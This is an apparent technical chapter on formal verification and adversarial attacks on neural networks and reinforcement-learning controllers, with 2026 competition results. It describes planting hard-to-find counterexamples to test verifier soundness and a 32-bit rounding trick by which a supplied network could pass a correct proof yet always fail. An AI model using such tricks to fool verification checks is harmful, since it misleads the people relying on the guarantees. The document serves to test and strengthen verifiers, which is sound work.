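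When a proof fails, a verifier can use its lower bound to choose inputs to test for a counterexample. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* runs the network on the inputs where the lower bound is smallest. In the two-input network with c = 1.99, the linear bound is −0.01 − x₁, which is smallest at x₁ = 1. The real margin is −0.01 at every point with x₁ = 1, so each of these points is a counterexample.

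The results of SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal tool in the 2026 competition, indicate that a basic attack can find many counterexamples. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples (85% as many as α,β-CROWN) but only 544 proofs (27% as many). On 60 difficult problems from Kaulen's six networks, each tool found 11 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN also proved 27 properties, while SuperSimple proved none. On these benchmarks, the more elaborate methods therefore help mainly with proofs, although some of the undecided problems may contain counterexamples that neither tool found.

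### An attack that uses the verifier's search

A gradient attack can get stuck, as it does in the flat quarter of the two-input square. Searching over the signs of the ReLU inputs avoids this. With c = 1.99, the margin is 1.99 − 2x₁ wherever both sums are positive, and linear programming finds the minimum of −0.01 at x₁ = 1 without needing a starting point. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) built an attack that optimises over a network's linear regions. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) adapted the bounding and splitting of α,β-CROWN to look for counterexamples.

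The attack needs a different search order from the verifier. A proof has to raise the bound in every case, so verifiers typically split the case with the lowest bound first, which produces many cases with few signs fixed in each. An actual counterexample has a definite sign at every ReLU, so the attack tries to fix many signs quickly:

1. Gradient attacks collect near misses, which are altered images with a small but still positive margin.
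2. The search splits on several ReLUs at once and computes a bound for each resulting case. It drops every case with a positive bound, since those contain no counterexample, and chooses a limited number of the rest at random, favouring low bounds. It then splits the chosen cases again.
3. In the most promising cases, it also fixes the signs that most near misses share. An exact solver searches what remains, which is a much smaller problem.
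4. At the same time, a second search starts from one of the best near misses. It keeps most of that image's signs, frees those on which the near misses disagree, and uses the solver to find the best combination.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 3,200 hard images from six networks. On these images, AutoAttack and two gradient attacks with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts had found no counterexample, and verifiers had found no proof. The new attack broke 88 of them. The exact solver, working alone with the same one-hour limit, broke 56. Square Attack, with more steps than usual, broke 7, and the five other attacks tested each broke at most 2.

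Most of the gain on the hardest digit network came from the search around near misses. The search guided by the verifier's bounds broke 6 images, adding the shared signs raised this to 10, and adding the search around near misses raised it to 32. Successful attacks on this network averaged 167 seconds, compared with 2,210 for the exact solver.

The new attack still left 97% of the hard images undecided. One CIFAR-10 network had a verified accuracy of 9.00% and an accuracy of 21.07% under the earlier attacks. The new attack broke another 26 images, which lowered the accuracy under attack only to 20.81%. It also takes minutes, while a gradient attack takes seconds, so it makes sense only after faster attacks have failed, and only on networks small enough for a verifier. In the conference talk *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang says that α,β-CROWN now includes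 the new attack.

### Refining the proof and retraining the network

A counterexample can also improve the next attempt at a proof. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, in which a verifier analyses a simplified version of the system. If it finds a failure there, it tries the same input on the real system. If the real system also fails, the claim is false. Otherwise, the failure came from the simplification, so the verifier makes the simplified version more precise and tries again.

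The linear bound for the two-input network is such a simplification. With c = 2.5, it gives a margin of −0.5 at (1, 0), which would be a failure. Running the network there gives a margin of 0.5, so the failure is not real and the verifier needs to split. With c = 1.99, the same point is a real failure. An attack can save several of these rounds by finding a real failure early. CLEVEREST, a tool that *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) cites, uses adversarial attacks to speed up this kind of verification.

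Developers can also train the network on the counterexamples, but if they rely on attacks alone, the network may become hard to verify as well as hard to break. Zhang and colleagues found nearly all their hard images in networks trained on attacked images. One of these networks labelled 74.18% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 9.14% of the test images remained undecided. A second network, trained with a method designed to allow proofs, labelled only 60.86% of unchanged images correctly, but none remained undecided and its verified accuracy was higher, at 50.15% compared with 44.35%. An operator may reasonably prefer the second network if a guarantee matters more than ordinary accuracy.

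### The 2026 competition

The main track of the 2026 verification competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems on 467 networks. Each problem had a time limit, often a few minutes or less. Each benchmark counted equally, with 100 points for the best tool on it. These are the results of the top five tools and SuperSimple:

| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Disproved | Penalties | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
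| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 1,382 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 |

The undecided column includes problems that a tool did not attempt. Not every penalty is for a false proof.

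α,β-CROWN decided 94% of the problems. Image classifiers and an object detector account for all but two of the 208 it left undecided, and two small vision transformers alone account for 77. Vibecheck came close behind in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and it received no penalties.

In 2025 the main track had 16 benchmarks, and the organisers ranked seven tools, compared with 13 tools in 2026. α,β-CROWN proved 1,493 properties in 2025 and disproved 1,082. The higher totals in 2026 don't measure progress, because the organisers had added benchmarks. In both years, the best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth, partly because of penalties. It received 86 of its 94 penalties on the sentence benchmark, where it scored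 nothing despite solving 89% of the problems.

### Network size and language models

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for it. These properties ranged from allowing a change to only one pixel to allowing changes to every pixel. The two vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters each, yet α,β-CROWN left 39% of their 200 problems undecided.

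The size of the input region and the number of ReLUs that can change sign within it matter more. The ReluSplitter benchmark isolates the second factor by rewriting existing networks so that they compute the same outputs but contain more ReLUs whose sign is uncertain. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 of the benchmark's problems, which include some of the original networks. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved only 28 of the 96 properties that hold.

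These methods are far from able to verify large language models. A model with 7 billion parameters is more than 90,000 times as large as the bigger of the two transformers, which have only two or three layers each. Their designers had also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. Even in the competition's sentence benchmark, the verifier examines only a small classifier, with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters, that receives sentences already encoded by a language model. A proof about this classifier does not cover how the language model would encode a sentence the developers had not tried.

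*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) uses interval bounds to certify whole sequence models that process text one step at a time, in some cases for contexts of any length. But claims that commercial language models are trustworthy still rest on attacks and random tests. A proof would also need a precise definition of failure, which does not exist for most of the behaviour people want from a chatbot.

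### How testers disprove a verifier

A verifier is sound only if every proof it reports is correct, so one false proof refutes a claim of soundness. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the vision transformer benchmark. Other tools could not check these answers because none had found a counterexample to any of the properties. The benchmark's designers had already removed every image that a strong gradient attack could break. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

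Zhou and colleagues therefore built networks with known failures that ordinary attacks could not find. They started with random inputs of 10 to 75 values. For each network, they chose ten of these inputs and placed a counterexample near each one, changing every value by nearly the full ε. They then trained the network towards two conflicting goals. It had to give the wrong label at each planted point, but only by a small margin, and the right label on every perturbed input that an attack produced. To stop the network from relearning old mistakes, they kept training it on the perturbations from the previous 300 rounds.

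Zhou and colleagues kept only the planted counterexamples that survived AutoAttack and a 5,000-step gradient attack with 1,000 restarts. This left 206 counterexamples across 26 networks. They are hard to find because the misclassified region around each one is very small. In two networks that the researchers measured, the nearest correctly labelled input was on average less than 0.001 away from the counterexample.

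Three well-known verifiers reported proofs for properties with planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on two networks that use average pooling, a step that replaces each small patch of values with its mean. Both tools use a library called auto_LiRPA, which computed bounds as if neighbouring patches never overlapped, although they did in these networks, and gave no warning. The developers have since fixed this fault. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs on one convolutional network and on both transformers, including all ten planted cases on one of them. Its developers suspect the connection to the external solver but have not identified the exact cause. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, although neither could handle the transformers.

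Agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence that a proof is correct if the verifiers share code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT produced the same false proofs because both used the same library to compute bounds.

The 2026 competition produced a result like the one from 2023. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full credit. Its answers may all be correct, but ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks and came tenth overall, so its reported proofs need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

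Testers can also look for verifier bugs without knowing a counterexample. Suppose a verifier computes that a node's value lies between 0 and 1.5 throughout the region. If running the network on an input from that region gives the node a value of 2, the verifier has a bug, even if its final answer is correct. ACT checks its own bounds this way, but such checks can catch only errors that show up at the sampled inputs.

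### Rounding errors in proofs

Someone who supplies a network for verification could exploit the rounding that many verifiers ignore. Suppose the margin is

(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 − 0.5

and x lies between 1 and 2. In exact arithmetic, the margin is x − 0.5, which is at least 0.5, so the proof is easy. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding x changes nothing. The deployed margin is −0.5 for every input in the region, and the network always fails despite a mathematically correct proof.

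A verifier can guard against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, the first sum then lies between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, and the final range is −0.5 to 7.5, so the verifier does not produce a proof. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

In ordinary networks, the effect of rounding is often tiny. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* describes a recheck of 208,020 certificates with outward rounding. All of them held, and the bounds fell by at most a few parts in 10¹¹. Rounding could still matter for a network designed to deceive a verifier or one with a margin very close to zero.

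### Proofs that another program can check

Unlike a counterexample, a verifier's report that a property holds usually comes with nothing to check, so the user has to trust thousands of lines of code. Some verifiers therefore produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check.

For the two-input network with c = 2.5, the proof could consist of the three final cases and a short argument for each. When x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. When x₁ + x₂ is positive and x₁ − x₂ is negative, the margin is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is also at least 0.5 because neither input exceeds 1. When both expressions are positive, the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁, which is again at least 0.5. The checker confirms these inequalities and that the three cases cover the square. This check does not depend on how the verifier chose the splits, so a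 bug in that part of the verifier cannot make the checker accept a false proof.

Zhou and colleagues point out that existing methods for producing proofs work only with particular verifiers and cannot test the others. The competition does not yet require proofs, though its organisers call this a long-term goal. Proofs also get longer as the number of cases grows, and the checker has to account for the arithmetic the deployed network uses. A checker that used exact fractions would accept the proof for the network with 100,000,000 in its formula, even though the deployed version fails on every input.

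## Verifying an agent that attacks have not broken

A proof about an agent has to cover its environment as well as its network, because each action changes the next input. The verifier therefore needs a model of how the environment responds, and it has to follow the network and the model together through many steps. Looseness in the bounds at one step widens the range of inputs the verifier must consider at the next.

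A cart on a line shows how quickly a verifier's error can grow. The cart's position x starts between −1 and 1, the controller outputs u = −x, and each step moves the cart by 0.1u. The new position is therefore 0.9x, and after 20 steps the cart is within 0.13 of the centre. A verifier that bounds the controller and the cart separately uses only the fact that x and u both lie between −1 and 1, so it puts the new position between −1.1 and 1.1. This range grows by 10% per step and reaches −6.7 to 6.7 after 20 steps. Keeping track of how u depends on x removes the error here, but with a real network and nonlinear physics some error usually remains.

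### Guaranteed action values

Claims about a single decision avoid this problem. If a verifier cannot rule out that a classifier's label changes within ε, it can flag the image, but an agent mid-episode still has to act. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) therefore uses bound propagation to choose the action. Its method, CARRL, works with agents that learn a Q-value for each action. Like pessimistic Q-learning, CARRL takes the action whose worst case is best, which it judges by a guaranteed lower bound on each action's Q-value over all states within ε of the observation.

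Suppose a robot is uncertain where a pedestrian is. Depending on the pedestrian's true position, the Q-value of going straight is between 0.2 and 0.9, and that of turning right is between 0.5 and 0.7. CARRL turns right because that action has the higher minimum Q-value. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) added a certificate, which in this case guarantees that turning right is at most 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 worse than the best action for the true state, even though the agent can't observe that state.

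The calculation takes about 2 milliseconds per decision in a pedestrian simulation, which is fast enough to run live. On CartPole, where the highest possible return is 200, an attack with ε = 0.075 lowered an ordinary agent's return to 105, and CARRL restored it to 200.

However, the certificate gives little information about return. It bounds the network's Q-values, which are only estimates, and Everett and colleagues assume that the network has learned them perfectly. When they made ε too large, the robot ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal, partly because the range of states then included some unlike those in training. Even with perfect Q-values, the possible losses add up over an episode. A gap of 0.4 at each of 20 steps allows a total loss of 8, while the reward for reaching the goal is only 1.

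Sensor noise causes a similar problem. For normally distributed errors, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of them. Over 100 independent measurements, the chance that every error stays within ε is below 1%.

### Unrolling the agent and its environment

To prove a claim about several steps, a verifier can unroll the agent by chaining copies of its network, with conditions between them that describe the environment. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents whiRL 2.0, a tool that runs two checks on such a chain of k steps. The first looks for a run that starts in an allowed state and reaches a bad one. Finding such a run disproves the claim, but finding none rules out only bad runs of that length.

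The second question is about k steps that begin in any state, not just an allowed starting state. Suppose an agent must keep raising its output from time to time, and k is 2. If every two consecutive steps, from any state, include an increase, the agent raises its output at least once every two steps, however long it runs. This method is called k-induction. If the verifier finds two consecutive steps without an increase, they may begin in a state the agent never reaches, so the verifier tries a larger k.

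Amir and colleagues applied whiRL 2.0 to three agents that manage computer networks. One of them, Aurora, sets the rate at which a computer sends data, based on three measurements for each of its last ten decisions. An earlier version of the tool had found that Aurora may lower its rate even when its whole history shows excellent conditions. whiRL 2.0 proved that Aurora eventually raises its rate if those conditions last, using k = 2 and taking a few seconds. Proving that Aurora eventually lowers its rate under lasting poor conditions required k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

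Pensieve chooses the resolution of streamed video. The earlier tool had found a violation of the rule that Pensieve should raise the resolution when downloads are fast, but had not determined whether Pensieve follows the rule that it should lower the resolution when they are slow. whiRL 2.0 proved the second rule for four-second pieces of video that take 4 to 15 seconds to download. The formal version of that rule requires only that the highest resolution is never the agent's first choice.

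The third agent, DeepRM, assigns jobs to a cluster of computers. The earlier tool had proved that DeepRM does not prefer to wait when the cluster is idle and the queue is full of small jobs. It had also found cases where DeepRM failed to wait when the cluster was full. whiRL 2.0 then proved that, for any queue of identical jobs, DeepRM always prefers scheduling the second job to waiting, whatever resources are free. The first property therefore held because of a defect, which also makes DeepRM fail to wait every time the cluster is full and the queued jobs are identical.

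These proofs need almost no model of how the environment behaves because the claims specify what the agent measures. The Aurora proofs, for example, assume that network conditions stay excellent or poor whatever Aurora does, so they do not cover cases in which Aurora causes congestion by raising its sending rate.

### Invariants and Lyapunov functions

An invariant is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If the set contains every allowed starting state and no bad state, checking that one step from each state in the set stays in the set is enough to prove safety for all time, as in the cersyve benchmark. Because the check covers only one step, errors in the bounds cannot build up.

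For the cart, the range from −1 to 1 is an invariant, because 0.9x lies in it whenever x does. The same check can include attacks. If a false observation shifts the apparent position by e, the new position is 0.9x − 0.1e, which stays in the range as long as e is between −1 and 1. Even the optimal adversary cannot push the cart out of the range with errors of that size.

A Lyapunov function V also proves that the system approaches its goal. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and for some fixed κ between 0 and 1 it satisfies

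V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(current state)

For the cart without false observations, V = x² works with κ = 0.1, because the next value of V is 0.81x², which is less than 0.9x². After t steps, V is at most 0.9ᵗ times its starting value, so the cart approaches the centre.

A neural controller may satisfy this inequality only in some states. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) choose a box of states and a threshold ρ. They then check that every state in the box with V below ρ satisfies the inequality and leads to another state in the box. V cannot rise from any of these states, so the system stays among them and approaches its goal. Earlier methods required the inequality throughout the box and then certified only the largest region inside it bounded by a single value of V. For a two-dimensional version of the cart, that region is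 a circle, while the new condition certifies the whole square around it, an area 27% larger.

Attacks can help find a controller and a Lyapunov function V, which is harder than checking them. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020), a learner trains both networks, a solver looks for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions, and the learner trains again on those states. The solver cannot miss a violation in the region it searches, so when it finds none, the conditions are proved for that region. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) uses an exact solver to find the states with the largest violations.

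Running such solvers throughout training takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues instead used gradient attacks to find counterexamples and ran α,β-CROWN after training. They produced the first proofs of this kind for neural controllers that cannot observe the full state, using a pendulum and a two-dimensional quadrotor. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) also uses gradient attacks during training. *PolarNet* (2026) describes the common practice of considering a controller stable once the search finds no counterexample. This is justified only if the search was exhaustive.

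Yang and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are exact and that only the starting conditions are uncertain, so their proofs do not cover a gust of wind or a false sensor reading. To cover these, the one-step check must include them, as in the cart example.

### Adding noise to certify the return

An agent can change many of its actions under attack and still earn a good return. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return directly. Their agent adds Gaussian noise to every observation before passing it to the policy, so a small change by an attacker has only a limited effect on the probabilities of different episodes.

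Suppose the noisy agent earns a return of at least 150 with probability p when nobody attacks it. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let B be the largest Euclidean length allowed for all the attacker's changes over the episode combined. Under attack, the probability of earning at least 150 is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If p is 0.95 and B equals σ, the guaranteed probability is 0.74. If B is twice σ, it falls to 0.36. Kumar and colleagues proved that this kind of guarantee holds even when the attacker chooses each change after seeing the earlier states, observations and actions.

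The method needs neither the network's weights nor equations for the environment, so it can handle networks too large for a verifier. But the tester has to estimate p from sample episodes. If 960 of 1,000 episodes reach 150, the tester can be 95% confident that p is at least about 0.95. The certificate holds with the same confidence and applies only to the noisy agent in the environment the tester sampled.

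Long episodes make the guarantee much weaker. The Hopper attacks described earlier could change each of 11 state values by 0.075 at every step. Over 1,000 steps, the combined length of these changes can reach 7.9. To keep B equal to σ, the noise would have to be about 100 times as large as each change, which would hide the readings the robot needs to stay upright. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also certifies a lower bound on total reward, but works with the probability distributions an attack can produce instead of individual observations.

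### Ordinary testing compared with verification

In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) compared the results of ordinary test episodes with those of a verifier on the same agents. In their first task, an agent crosses a grid with randomly placed obstacles. They tested 25 versions for 500 episodes each, about 120,000 actions per version, and saw no collisions.

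They then checked the rule that the agent must not move towards an obstacle its sensors detect. Their verifier, ProVe, uses interval bounds and input splitting to divide the input region into safe and unsafe parts. The adversarial rate is the unsafe share of the region. Finally, they started new episodes near the violations that ProVe had found. They repeated the experiment with a simulated wheeled robot that navigates by distance sensors:

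| | Grid | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate in ordinary episodes | 0% | 1–2% |
| Adversarial rate | 0.05–0.09% | 0.8–2.8% |
| Collision rate when starting near a violation | 1.1–2.1% | 17–23% |

The verifier found unsafe inputs in every agent, and robots that started near them collided roughly ten times as often or more. Robots trained with another algorithm, TD3, gave similar results. The unsafe inputs were specific to each agent. When the other robots started near the first robot's unsafe inputs, only 1% to 3% of episodes ended in a collision, about the usual rate. The unsafe regions also moved during training.

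Other methods might also have found these inputs. If the 120,000 actions in the grid tests had sampled the checked region evenly, they would have included at least 60 violations. The agents must therefore rarely encounter the unsafe inputs on their normal routes, and feeding random inputs directly to the network might have exposed some violations quickly. Corsi and colleagues did not compare ProVe with a gradient attack.

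An adversarial rate of zero would prove that the agent never collides in the grid task, because the rule there covers every possible collision. The rules in the navigation task cover only some collisions, so the agent could still collide even if the rate were zero.

### The 2026 ARCH competition

The ARCH competition tests verifiers on neural controllers connected to equations of motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its 12 benchmarks, which include a car, a quadrotor, pendulums and a docking spacecraft. Most verifiers compute reachable sets, which contain every state the system could be in at each moment. If no reachable set contains a bad state, the system is safe for the period checked.

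The benchmarks contain 23 cases, and not every tool attempted all of them:

| Tool | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The results table lists immrax as disproving the attitude-control benchmark, but the accompanying text describes immrax as proving it. CORA's total includes a proof for CartPole that covers less than 3% of the intended starting region by volume.

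CORA first simulates random runs. If one fails, CORA computes a reachable set around that run to check that numerical error did not cause the failure. If none fails, it attempts a proof. Some disproofs needed only a simple search. For the airplane and one of the double pendulums, JuliaReach found a failure by starting every uncertain value at its maximum.

No tool solved the spacecraft benchmark as stated. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's reachable set grows too large to be useful, as the cart's range did. JuliaReach proved the property only after the range of starting speeds was halved. Training a controller to be robust can make proofs easier. On a navigation task, CORA needed 412 seconds for an ordinary controller and 2 seconds for a robustly trained one.

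Some results depended more on the model of the environment than on the network. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller works when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. Another tool, immrax, which can only model continuous updates, found that the same controller fails.

In VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance benchmark, an aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below. The full claim covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools checked only two strategies, always choosing the middle option or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. At a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the system is safe with the first strategy and fails with the second. At 19.5 feet per second it is safe with both, but this does not prove the full claim, because the most dangerous choice at each step may not produce the most dangerous encounter. A single-step attack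 may miss the worst episode for the same reason.

All the networks had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same set of solved cases as in 2025, when the competition used the same benchmarks.

### Which parts to attack and which to prove

The tester should attack the complete agent first, starting episodes at the extremes of the allowed starting region and then using a trained adversary. If those attacks fail, the tester should verify safety rules for single decisions, which doesn't require a model of the environment. If a state violates a rule, the tester can start new episodes from that state and search for a way to reach it from the allowed starting states.

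An agent with a camera is usually too large to verify as a whole, but the tester can split it into parts. Suppose a vision network estimates the cart's position and passes the estimate to the small controller. The invariant proof holds for any error up to 1, so the tester can attack the vision network by searching for an image that makes its estimate wrong by more than 1. If the tester finds one, the proof no longer covers the complete agent. If the attack fails, the tester can conclude only that the cart stays in range as long as the vision error never exceeds 1, because the failed attack doesn't prove that the error stays within that limit.

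The model of the world must be tested too. It is a claim that every real step stays within the range the model allows, and that range depends on assumptions about friction, delays, disturbances and other people's behaviour. A single recorded step outside that range disproves it. With position errors of up to 1, the model allows a cart at 0.5 to move anywhere between 0.35 and 0.55. If a real cart moves from 0.5 to 0.6, the proof does not apply to it. The tester should therefore compare the model with recordings from the real machine, including some made with worn parts, heavy loads and slow processors. Even if all the recordings agree with the model, a safety claim about the real machine still depends partly on testing.
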